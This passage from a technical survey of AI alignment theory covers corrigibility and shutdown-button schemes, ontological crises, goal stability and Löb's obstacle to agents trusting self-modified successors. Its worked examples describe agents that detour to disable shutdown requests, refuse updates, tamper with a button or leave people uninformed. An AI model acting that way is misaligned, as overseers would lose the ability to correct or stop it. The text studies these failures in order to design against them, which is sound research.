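Causal indifference, a variant reviewed in *Human Control* (2023), makes more progress on successors. The agent evaluates its plans as if something outside the situation had set the button, once to "pressed" and once to "not pressed". In the coin example, a setting imposed from outside carries no information about the coin, so the arm gains nothing. In the machinery example, if the agent gives both settings equal weight, the obedient machines score about 5 and the others −495. The agent still has no incentive to keep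 people properly informed, and people who don't know that something is wrong will not press the button.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims to meet all five conditions and a sixth. The claim depends on three formal assumptions, on an environment that suits a penalty term in the agent's utility function, and on physical design measures that make tampering with the button unlikely.

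Hudson instead lets the agent refuse updates but removes its reason to do so. In one of his examples, an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, but can first detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose that, under the original goal, going straight and refusing to shut down is worth 10, the detour 9, and going straight and complying 5. Hudson's transformation rewards each choice with the value the agent predicts it would have if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting them. Going straight then scores 10 if the agent refuses updates and 10.1 if it accepts them, while the detour scores at most 9.1. The agent considers only the reward for its present choice, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

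He proves that this works for any goal that places no value on which goal the agent has, and that the agent loses no performance before the first update request. Designers must still ensure that interfering with the update channel has at least a slight downside for the agent, because the method does not discourage interference that has none. An extension is needed for the agent to pass the property on to new agents, and it assumes that the actions that would create agents without the property are already known.

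*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate utility functions in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. Ranking the task last in effect settles the conflict between conditions 4 and 5. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation for agents that create further agents, even when they have learned the five functions imperfectly. He also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent that an adversary has modified arbitrarily will ever violate corrigibility. Certification is feasible, however, over a fixed, finite period. Chip designers face a similar limit and likewise keep to what they can verify.

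The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the difficulty is as general as this work implies. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he argues that an agent may care about several things, and that if human welfare is among them, resisting shutdown could defeat its own purposes. He also questions Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better with the button unpressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows and not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks.

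These are fair objections to the claim that nearly every agent would resist. They help less with choosing an invariant, because builders most need to correct an AI when they have failed to give it proper concern for people, and obedience like the dog's would itself have to survive every rewrite.

### When the world turns out to be different

A shutdown rule that mentions programmers and a button has meaning only within a description of the world that includes them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls such a description an ontology. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a better description in which its goal is no longer well defined. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that has learned classical physics must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum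 physics, its new description may not include atoms as basic objects.

In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. Its utility function assigns values to the four cells in its old description, none of which is a cell in the new one.

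de Blanc looks for a translation between the two descriptions that lets each one predict the other as accurately as possible, both in how actions change the agent's position and in what it sees. A computer search gave this result:

| Cell in the new description | Cell in the old description |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

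The agent should therefore stand in cell 5, which agrees with common sense. This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If its goal had been to stand in the old cell 3, the same table would give the new cell 4 a utility of 1 and the new cell 3 a utility of about 0.5, a preference nobody specified. A different but equally reasonable translation could reverse that preference, and an agent could be consistent under reflection with either translation. A theorem proved in the old description cannot determine which translation to use, so the rule for translating the goal has to be part of the invariant.

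de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, becomes too slow for large ones and does not apply if the agent's sensors change. One can avoid the crisis altogether by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, as AIXI does, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same. He rejects this because a reward signal only stands in for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may manipulate it. That is the reward-channel problem again.

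### Letting the goal change slowly

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has tried both keeping the goal fixed and letting it change. In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), he calls an AI "steadfast" if it pursues the same goals over a long period. He proposed a fixed architecture in which a component outside the AI scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal, which includes preserving the architecture. The title comes from a friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep reminding it of what it set out to do.

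He conjectured, without proof, that such a system would keep its architecture as long as the evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He expected it to be harder to build an evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes while preserving the goal's spirit, because that spirit is very subjective.

By 2024, he no longer trusted fixed components in AI at or above the human level, because the adaptable parts of a system will often find ways around the unchangeable ones. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, instead gives the AI a goal about how its goals may change. Let G(*t*) be its goals at time *t*, and let *d* measure the distance between two sets of goals. For goal stability, each change must be smaller than the one before by a factor *c* below 1:

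d(G(*t*+N), G(*t*)) < *c* · d(G(*t*), G(*t*−N))

If the first change has size 1 and *c* is 0.9, all the changes add up to less than 10. Random events will keep disturbing the goals, so Goertzel expects small fluctuations to continue.

He uses the contraction mapping theorem to argue that the system settles down. Under the theorem, if a process brings every pair of starting points closer together by a factor below 1, repeating it leads from any starting point to the same final one. His condition does not show that every pair gets closer, because it compares only one system's successive goals, not the goals of different systems. Gandhi and the paperclip maximiser could both satisfy it while their goals remained as far apart as before. If the theorem did apply, both would end with the same goal, whatever goal their builders chose at the start.

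"Moderated goal evolution" allows more movement. In one version the goals may change by at most a fixed amount *k* in each interval, and the argument rests on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a suitable process has at least one fixed point, meaning a state that it leaves unchanged. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Compactness:** the system's possible states stay within a limited region, for instance because its hardware is limited.
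- **Convexity:** a weighted average of two workable patterns of behaviour is also workable.
- **Continuity:** small changes now lead to small changes later, at least in the probabilities of different behaviours.

Schauder's theorem does not establish how many fixed points there are or provide a way to find one. Goertzel expects a very capable AI to search for one by simulating variants of itself. Limiting how fast the goals can change also doesn't determine where they end up, since with *k* = 0.01 they can still move a distance of 10 in 1,000 intervals.

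Goertzel offers only proof sketches and lists seven ways the contraction argument could fail. For example, the environment may be too noisy, the distance measure may miss the differences that matter, or later self-modifications may erode the metagoal. He is not looking for guarantees, and his suggested hybrid would even let a system abandon both kinds of restraint if it could not otherwise survive or grow.

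### Why settling down is a poor test

A process that stops when its result meets its own standards may stop in the wrong place. Armstrong makes this criticism in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, where he applies it to successor agents, to the extrapolation of human wishes and to reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting one's principles and judgements until they fit together. In each case the stopping test is self-referential. Someone revising their morality, for example, stops when the result is consistent, without checking it against the values they began with.

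Errors make this worse. Armstrong gives the example of a person trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. The two are hard to balance, and the person could make the problem much easier at any point by dropping one of them. Nothing in the process is then likely to bring the dropped value back. Mistakes therefore tend to produce a stable answer too early, and its stability looks like success.

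The criticism applies to both Goertzel's fixed points and the rounds of extrapolation in the 2004 essay. Tracking the distance between the present person and the extrapolated one, as the essay proposes, is a partial safeguard. As that distance grows, Yudkowsky wants the AI to require much more agreement to act on a wish than to heed a warning.

Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy. One is to stay near the starting point, and another is to specify the right values in advance. A third is to identify the features of bad end states and try to avoid such states, for instance by requiring the final values to be about as complex as human ones. The fourth is to reduce errors in the process, which includes finding a way for an agent to build successors that reliably share its properties.

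## Why can a proof-based agent not fully trust a successor as strong as itself?

An agent that acts only on what it can prove cannot, in general, prove that it is safe to hand control to an exact copy of itself. The reason is a theorem about proof systems that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This is a logical flaw in the approach Yudkowsky called for in 2005, in which an agent proves that its successors share its properties.

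### Proofs, provability and soundness

A proof system consists of axioms, which are statements taken as given, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. Peano Arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, has simple axioms such as "x + 0 = x". It also has a principle of induction: if a claim is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every whole number. A short program can check a proof, even one that is very hard to find.

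In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that a system of this kind can express statements about its own proofs. He gave every statement and proof a code number. "The number n encodes a proof of A" is then a claim about the arithmetical properties of n, much like "n is prime". The claim that some number encodes a proof of A is therefore also a statement of arithmetic, which logicians write as □A and read as "A is provable".

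If A is "the tank will not overflow", then □A is the statement that the system can prove the tank will not overflow. If a system proves A, it can also prove □A, because it can check the proof. Inferring A from □A requires trust in the system. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, so that "if □A, then A" holds for every statement A.

Soundness is stronger than consistency, which only means that the system never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Suppose someone adds the axiom "Peano Arithmetic contains a contradiction" to Peano Arithmetic. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so Peano Arithmetic, if consistent, cannot refute the new axiom. The enlarged system is then consistent too, but it proves a false statement, which an agent relying on the system would accept without ever contradicting itself.

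### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the idea of rewriting by proof a precise form a year before Yudkowsky's essay. His machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with:

- a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one;
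- a proof searcher, which tries out candidate rewrites together with programs that generate proofs about them;
- a set of axioms, which describes the hardware, the initial software, the costs of computing, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment.

The utility function is typically the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The machine installs a new program only if the searcher has proved a statement of this form:

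expected utility if the machine switches at time *t* > expected utility if it does not switch at time *t*

The time *t* lies slightly in the future because checking the result and making the switch both take time. The new program can then overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. It can also change the utility function, but only if the change scores better by the old function. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the Gödel machine is a realistic agent.

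Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", in the narrow sense that switching to it has a higher expected value than not switching. A machine that does not switch goes on searching, so the value of not switching includes all the better rewrites it might find later. Suppose the present program would earn 60 if it never changed, and the searcher finds a rewrite that would earn 70 but delete the searcher. If continuing to search has an expected value of 80, the rewrite fails the condition even though it improves on the present program. The machine therefore doesn't get stuck with the first improvement it finds, but it can only consider rewrites whose benefits follow from its axioms.

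The searcher has a weaker guarantee. It gives each proof-generating program a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length, so its total running time is at most a constant multiple of what the best such program would need. That constant can be enormous, because a program of 100 binary instructions may get a share of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which multiplies the time by about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber expects the machine to improve its searcher once it can prove that doing so helps.

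His optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent. He argues that if a rewrite were not the best option, a consistent system could not prove that it was. This works when a finite calculation could settle the comparison, because the system could then refute any false claim about it. For other comparisons, the system must be sound, since a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. The descriptions of the hardware and environment must also be accurate, or the theorems the machine proves may not hold for its actual hardware and environment.

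Researchers still propose that self-modifying programs prove their changes before making them. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that if every modification must come with a proof, people can prove properties even of programs that change their own rules as they run.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper is much simpler. It has a goal rather than a utility function, and it takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves the goal.

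Suppose a controller sets the inflow valve of a water tank each day, with the goal that the tank never overflows. It opens the valve to a given setting only if it can prove that the setting is safe. Otherwise it keeps the valve shut, which is always safe. Its proof system, S, includes Peano Arithmetic and an accurate description of the tank.

The controller now considers installing a successor on a faster computer. The successor has the same goal, uses the same proof system and follows the same rule. It can find proofs that the old controller could not find in time, so it will keep the valve open more often and deliver more water. Installing the successor is an action like any other, so the old controller must first prove that the tank will not overflow under the successor's control.

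A controller could verify its successor by working out every setting the successor will choose and checking each one, but then it would not need the successor. Under the Vingean principle, the agent must instead trust its successor without predicting its particular actions. The principle is named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author cannot work out exactly what a character much cleverer than the author would do.

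Yudkowsky's passenger, who could predict that he would reach the airport but not which turns the driver would take, trusted his driver in this way. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, gives the corresponding rule in the theory of tiling agents. The agent may refer to its successor's actions only in general statements, such as "every setting that the successor chooses is safe", and not in specific ones, such as "the successor will choose 30 per cent".

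The principle matters even if no one builds a new machine, because an agent that plans to keep reasoning is relying on a slightly later version of itself. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know what those thoughts will be, or there would be no need to think them, but must expect them to aim at winning.

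The controller therefore knows only one general fact about the successor's choices, which is that whenever the successor opens the valve to some setting, S has proved that setting safe. The controller does not know what the proof will be, so it needs to know that whatever S proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is about how far a system can prove its own soundness:

If S proves "if □A, then A", then S proves A.

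A consistent system can therefore prove that its proofs of A can be trusted only when it can already prove A. If A is 0 = 1, "if □A, then A" amounts to the claim that S is consistent. S can therefore prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Gödel's coding makes it possible to construct a sentence L that is equivalent, within S, to "if S proves L, then A". The proof also needs three facts about provability:

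- **Necessitation:** if S proves X, then S proves □X.
- **Distribution:** S proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y, where the arrow means "if … then".
- **Transitivity:** S proves that if □X, then □□X.

Now assume that S proves □A → A. The following steps all take place in S:

1. L ↔ (□L → A), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → A), from step 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □L → (□□L → □A), from step 2 by distribution.
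4. □L → □□L, by transitivity.
5. □L → □A, from steps 3 and 4.
6. □L → A, from step 5 and the assumption.
7. L, because step 1 makes L equivalent to step 6.
8. □L, from step 7 by necessitation.
9. A, from steps 6 and 8.

The assumption appears only in step 6, but it is enough to prove A, whatever A is. This rules out the simplest way to make a system trust itself, which is to add an axiom that the enlarged system is sound. The enlarged system would then prove □A → A for every statement A, and would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

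Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that a similar proof of the theorem works if □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes", provided that the three facts hold and the agent can form sentences like L. Most standard logics of knowledge include the three facts, along with an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If an agent described by such a logic can also form sentences like L, it knows every statement, true or false. Defenders of these logics can reply that their agents cannot form such sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people can, and that an advanced artificial agent could too.

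### Deriving the obstacle

The controller can now try to approve its successor. Write Chosen(b) for "the successor opens the valve to setting b", and Safe(b) for "setting b does not make the tank overflow". The derivation goes as follows:

1. For every b, if Chosen(b), then □Safe(b). The controller can prove this by reading the successor's code.
2. The controller needs to prove that for every b, if Chosen(b), then Safe(b).
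3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs "if □Safe(b), then Safe(b)" for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this for a particular b only if S already proves Safe(b).
5. S does not prove Safe(b) for every b, because some settings are unsafe.
6. The general argument therefore fails, and the controller doesn't install the successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. Suppose that opening the valve fully would certainly flood the building, and that S proves this. The controller still can't use the successor's rule to prove that the successor won't open it fully. It can prove only that if the successor does, then S has proved the action safe and is therefore inconsistent. Ruling that out would require S to prove its own consistency.

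If the successor searches for proofs for only a fixed number of steps, the controller could run the whole search in advance. This is mathematically valid, but the controller would have to do all the work that the successor was meant to do.

The Löbian obstacle affects even the successor that should be easiest to verify, a program with the same goal, axioms and rule, even if the controller knows every line of its code. Yudkowsky's answer to Rice's theorem, to accept only programs that the agent can verify, therefore does not help here.

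Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes the same difficulty for a machine that doesn't modify itself. The machine may take a certain action once it has established a statement A, and it builds an assistant that uses the same proof system to look for proofs. When the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A, the machine can't act, because the report establishes only that A is provable, not A itself. The machine has to get the proof and check every line, though it knows in advance how the check will come out. It can't even rely on its own ability to prove A. It might have a short proof that A is provable and still be unable to act, because the proof of A is far too long to write down.

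One might hope to manage with many separate assurances instead of a general one. Suppose the controller proves that for every day n, S can prove that the setting on day n is safe. It would be natural to conclude that the setting is safe on every day, but Weaver shows that no consistent system of this kind always permits this step. His counterexample is the claim "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". S can prove that every instance of the claim is provable:

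- If n does not encode such a proof, a mechanical check confirms it, so S proves that instance.
- If n does encode such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that instance.

If S could go on to conclude that *no* number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency.

Paul Christiano argues in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that an agent that cannot believe its own beliefs are true has no obvious reason to think its continued existence is valuable. Under the strict rule, the tank controller can't justify leaving itself in charge tomorrow any more than it can justify installing a copy.

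### Running out of trusted successors

A system can prove the soundness of a weaker system, so an agent can approve successors that use weaker systems than its own. Let S₀ be Peano Arithmetic together with the description of the tank. Let S₁ be S₀ plus the axiom "if S₀ proves A, then A" for every statement A. Together, these axioms state that S₀ is sound. S₂ adds the soundness of S₁ in the same way, and S₃ adds the soundness of S₂.

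A controller that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂. In step 3 of the derivation, it now needs "if S₂ proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)", which is one of its own axioms. The successor can approve another controller by the same reasoning, but each rewrite uses up a level:

| Rewrites so far | Proof system in use | Systems it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S₃ | S₂, S₁, S₀ |
| 1 | S₂ | S₁, S₀ |
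| 2 | S₁ | S₀ |
| 3 | S₀ | None of these |

Each rewrite leaves the controller less able to justify further rewrites, and after three it can't approve even an exact copy of itself on this ground. "Weaker" here refers only to what the system can prove given unlimited time. The controller that uses S₀ might run on hardware a million times faster than the first one's and be much better at finding proofs about water tanks. Few of those proofs would depend on the extra axioms, so losing them might never affect how it sets the valve.

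Starting at a higher level allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many. An agent that is to rewrite itself 10,000 times in this way must start at level 10,000, and its builders must choose that number in advance. They could instead combine the axioms of all the finite levels into a single system, which proves the soundness of each level. An agent using this system could choose a first successor at level one million, or any other finite level, but each later successor would again have to be at a lower level than the one before. Logicians have also defined higher infinite levels, numbered by ordinals. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so these chains of successors also end.

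Builders can't avoid the problem by giving the successor a stronger system either. S₁ proves everything that S₀ proves, so a controller using S₀ that could prove S₁ sound could also prove S₀ sound.

### Does the Gödel machine avoid the obstacle?

Schmidhuber considers a closely related worry, that his condition for a rewrite seems to concern only the first change and so might allow destructive changes later. He replies that this is "fully taken care of", because the machine makes the first change only if it has proved that the change is useful once all its later effects are counted, including the further rewrites it makes possible. In his view, there is also no separate problem about whether to trust the program that judges the program that judges rewrites, because all these levels are "collapsed into one".

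Schmidhuber accepts that his Gödel machine has limits. Gödel's work implies that the machine must ignore any rewrite it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber also discusses Rice's theorem and Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, which concerns problems that have no fastest program, but he does not discuss Löb's theorem. He thinks the limits shouldn't worry anyone, because people could not do much better when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful.

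Weaver's argument suggests a problem with this reply, although he does not discuss the Gödel machine. Suppose the machine considers a rewrite that leaves its successor with a proof searcher and the same axioms. The value of the rewrite depends on the further changes the successor will make. The machine can prove that the successor will make a change only after proving it useful. To count those changes as benefits, the machine needs to infer from this that they will be useful, and Löb's theorem blocks this inference in general.

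Schmidhuber's theorem and the Löbian obstacle can both hold. The theorem applies to any rewrite for which the machine has found the required proof, but it does not establish that such a proof exists for any interesting rewrite. Schmidhuber proves it from outside the machine by assuming that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms. If his assumptions hold, the Löbian obstacle would not make a Gödel machine accept a harmful rewrite, but it could leave the machine unable to accept many good ones.

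Whether the obstacle blocks a rewrite depends on what the rewrite does. Some of Schmidhuber's examples seem to avoid it. In one, the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, but the machine is partway through a long preparatory calculation that brings no reward. It can prove that it should stop calculating and start pressing. Its successor doesn't need to prove anything, so the machine doesn't have to trust its successor's proofs.

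He also describes an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The agent can prove that it should go shopping now and leave less urgent decisions for later. Going shopping does not change the proof searcher. If the agent can show that its later rewrites will be worth about the same whether it goes or stays, their unknown value cancels out of the comparison.

A better proof searcher is harder to justify. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the trouble. He may well be right if the benefit is only that the problem solver gets more computing time. But if the benefit is that the machine will find and make rewrites sooner, it must first show that making rewrites sooner is good, which again requires trust in its own future proofs. The obstacle is therefore greatest for improvements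 to the machine's ability to improve itself, which is the ability the design was meant to provide. The machine may even favour rewrites that delete the proof searcher, because it can assess what remains without trusting any further proofs.

Schmidhuber notes that hardware can fail, and that a realistic machine would therefore prove only that its statements are probably true. Then a failed prediction would not contradict the axioms. But the machine would still reason about those probabilities in a formal system that includes arithmetic, and Löb's theorem applies to that system.

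### The 2004 verdict after 2013

The task Yudkowsky called "relatively straightforward" in 2004 turned out to be harder. In 2013, he and Herreshoff showed that the most obvious formal version does not work. Their paper also describes technical workarounds, which they regarded as only a partial answer to the underlying puzzle.

The result applies most directly to Yudkowsky's 2005 demand for an optimizer that proves that it follows the invariant. The chain of systems shows why the proof needs more than the assumption he allowed, that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. An optimizer that makes this assumption is using a stronger system than Peano Arithmetic, and the assumption does not imply that the stronger system is consistent. The optimizer could justify a successor that reasons without the assumption, but not one that also makes it.

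He may still have been right that this was the easiest of his three problems from 2004, since the 2013 result does not make the other two easier. But the institute where he worked no longer treated it as a problem that could be left for engineers to solve later. *Vingean Reflection*, a paper by Fallenstein and Soares that MIRI announced in *New report* (2015), describes the problem as ensuring that an agent reasons reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself, and counts this as one part of aligning AI with human interests. According to LessWrong's entry, work on tiling agents was the main attempt to "slowly get started" on formalizing such reasoning.

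Because of this obstacle, a controller that strictly follows its rule will refuse every successor as strong as itself and keep its old code, including the invariant. The danger is that its builders, who wanted a system that could improve, may respond by letting it accept rewrites on weaker evidence than proof. They would then give up the guarantee they required proofs to get.

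## Which logical repairs have been found, and what do they cost?

Löb's theorem stops the tank controller from proving that if its own proof system proves a setting safe, the setting is safe. Logicians have looked for a slightly different statement that the controller could prove and that would still justify installing a successor. They have found several candidates, but each gives up something a self-modifying agent might need.

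### A chain of systems that never runs out

A controller that starts with the system S₃ can approve three generations of successors before it runs out of weaker systems to trust. Section 4 of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes two ways to continue forever. The first, due to Marcello Herreshoff, is called Marcello's waterfall.

It uses an endless series of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each contains S₀, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the description of the tank. To this, Tₙ adds the following axiom for every statement A:

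If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then if Tₙ₊₁ proves A, A is true.

ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, is strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. A short mechanical check can determine whether a given number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The first controller checks the number 0, finds no such proof, and can then trust a successor that uses T₁. That successor checks 1 in the same way and can then trust a third controller that uses T₂.

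The waterfall avoids Löb's theorem because each system proves the soundness of the next system, not its own. The condition about ZFC is also essential. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, studies a closely related series. If Peano Arithmetic could prove that *every* system in that series proves the next one consistent, T₀ would contain a contradiction. The condition prevents this because, although each check is easy, proving that all of them succeed would prove ZFC consistent, which Peano Arithmetic can't do.

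The argument that T₀ is consistent, provided that ZFC is, has four steps:

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that encodes a contradiction in it. The extra axioms of Tₙ then have no effect, so Tₙ is just S₀. The system before it is S₁, the one before that is S₂, and T₀ is Sₙ.
2. ZFC proves that all of these systems are consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.
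3. Turned round, this means that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
4. If T₀ really did contain a contradiction, ZFC could verify it and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that.

Each controller therefore reasons as though it belonged to an ordinary finite chain whose end is too far away to find. It can always approve another successor, and no successor uses a system weaker than S₀. Builders who want stronger successors can start from a stronger base. But each system in the series is weaker than the one before, so a controller still can't approve an exact copy of itself. The systems are also unsound, because the chain has no real end.

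### The procrastination paradox

Suppose the tank needs flushing at least once, on any day at all, and a flush wastes a day's water. Each controller waits if it can prove that waiting will still lead to a flush, and otherwise flushes the tank itself. With the waterfall, every controller can reason as follows:

1. If I wait, my successor will take charge tomorrow.
2. My successor acts, or waits, only if its system proves that doing so leads to a flush on some day.
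3. I can prove that my successor's system is sound, so there will be a flush.
4. Waiting therefore achieves the goal, and it saves water.

In the procrastination paradox, every controller waits and none ever flushes the tank. Each controller has proved the false statement that a flush will happen on some day, but it will never encounter a contradiction, because no single day without a flush refutes the statement.

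The waterfall shares this fault with other constructions. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every system in an infinite series extends Peano Arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A model is a collection of objects that satisfies the axioms, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model the flush does happen, but on a day whose number can't be reached by counting.

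No real machine has infinitely many successors, and the last agent in a finite series would have none to wait for. But an agent that doesn't know when the series will end can't use this fact to decide when to act. The paradox also shows that a proof from such a system is weak evidence that something will eventually happen.

Proofs that something will *never* happen are safer to trust. If the tank overflowed on some day, Peano Arithmetic could prove it by calculating each event up to that day. A system that contained Peano Arithmetic and also proved that the tank never overflows would then be inconsistent. So if such a system is consistent, it can prove that the tank never overflows only if this is true, even if it proves false claims of other kinds.

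### Trusting only that the successor is consistent

Fallenstein's series, which came out of work with Christiano, uses this. It keeps the condition about ZFC, but under that condition Tₙ now asserts only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, not that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. If ZFC is consistent, every system in the series is sound, because the one axiom each adds to Peano Arithmetic is true.

The controller can still approve a successor if its goal is that the tank never overflows. The successor acts only if Tₙ₊₁ proves that the action leads to no overflow. If an overflow followed anyway, Tₙ₊₁ could prove that too and would be inconsistent. But Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so the controller can rule out an overflow. The same reasoning works for any goal whose failure a program could recognise after a finite calculation. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", on the assumption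 that a computer could in principle simulate the world up to any given time.

The systems get weaker along the series, but only slightly. Logicians measure a system's strength by an ordinal, one of the infinite levels mentioned earlier. Fallenstein points out that, since ordinals cannot decrease forever, all the systems from some point onwards must have the same ordinal.

This version avoids the procrastination paradox, because a controller that can rely only on the consistency of its successor's system can't conclude that a promised flush will happen. For the same reason, it can't delegate any task that has no deadline. A deadline makes a task checkable, since anyone can see by Friday evening whether somebody has flushed the tank. Each successor must still use a weaker system than its predecessor, so no successor can be an exact copy.

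### Parametric polymorphism through two rewrites

The second construction in the 2013 paper is Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, also known as model polymorphism. All the controllers use the same system, T. Its language has an extra symbol, κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. For every statement A(κ), T has this axiom:

If κ > 0 and T proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1) is true.

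The controller takes an action only if T proves that the tank will not overflow on any of the next κ days, counting today. It always has such an action, because it can shut the valve permanently.

Suppose Monday's controller wants to choose a setting for Monday and install a successor that takes over on Tuesday. It has to prove that this is safe for κ days from Monday. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, it proves directly that its setting for Monday is safe. From its successor's code, it can prove that whatever the successor does on Tuesday, T has proved that action safe for κ days from Tuesday. The axiom turns this into safety for κ − 1 days from Tuesday, which together with Monday makes κ days.

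On Tuesday, the successor wants to install a third controller for Wednesday. It reasons in the same way, with the same system and the same axiom, and the first rewrite has used nothing up. Monday's controller didn't have to foresee the second rewrite, because installing the third controller is just another action for which the successor needs a proof. If κ were 3, the work would divide like this:

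| Controller | Days it must cover | Proves directly | Relies on its successor for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's | Monday to Wednesday | Monday | Tuesday and Wednesday |
| Tuesday's | Tuesday to Thursday | Tuesday | Wednesday and Thursday |
| Wednesday's | Wednesday to Friday | Wednesday | Thursday and Friday |

Löb's theorem applies when a system proves "if A is provable, then A" for the same statement A. Here the conclusion is always about a number one smaller than the one in the proved statement. If A does not mention κ, as with 0 = 1, the axiom yields "if κ > 0 and T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". But T cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, so it can't use this to prove itself consistent. Adding "κ > 0" to T would make it inconsistent.

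A short induction shows that T is sound for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the special axiom is trivially true. If everything T proves is true when κ is n, then the axiom is true when κ is n + 1, and so is everything T proves from it. So if T proves that the tank is safe for κ days, the tank is safe for 3 days, for 3,000 and for any other number. People can establish T's soundness from outside the system, although T itself can't prove it.

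Parametric polymorphism also avoids the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is that, if κ > 0, the tank will be flushed within κ days, counting today. A controller that waits can rely on its successor only for the κ − 1 days starting tomorrow. That leaves no days if κ is 1, and the controller can't rule this out, so it has to flush the tank today. For a job that needs preparation, the builders must supply a deadline that gets a day closer with each handover.

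The main drawback is that a controller can trust an exact copy of itself only for goals that mention κ in the required way, not for arbitrary statements.

### A clone, a notebook and the urge to self-destruct

Fallenstein's series and parametric polymorphism both overcome the Löbian obstacle without procrastinating, so researchers needed harder tests to see what was still missing. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, describes three of these tests.

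In the imitation problem, an agent faces a difficult decision and sees an exact copy of itself make the same decision in the same situation. The agent can prove that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe, so it should be able to save time by taking the same action. A waterfall agent can't do this, because the copy uses the same system as the agent, not the next one in the series. Parametric polymorphism falls one day short, because the copy has proved its action safe for κ days from today, but the axiom lets the agent conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 days.

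A commenter on the summary argued that an agent shouldn't pass this test. If a perfect predictor told the agent that it was about to take some action, the agent could conclude that the action must be safe and take it, whatever it was. The author then added the condition that the copy must have worked out its decision itself, or have imitated a chain of copies that ends with one that did. The dispute resembles the procrastination paradox, since in both cases every agent relies on another's work and it's possible that none of them has done any.

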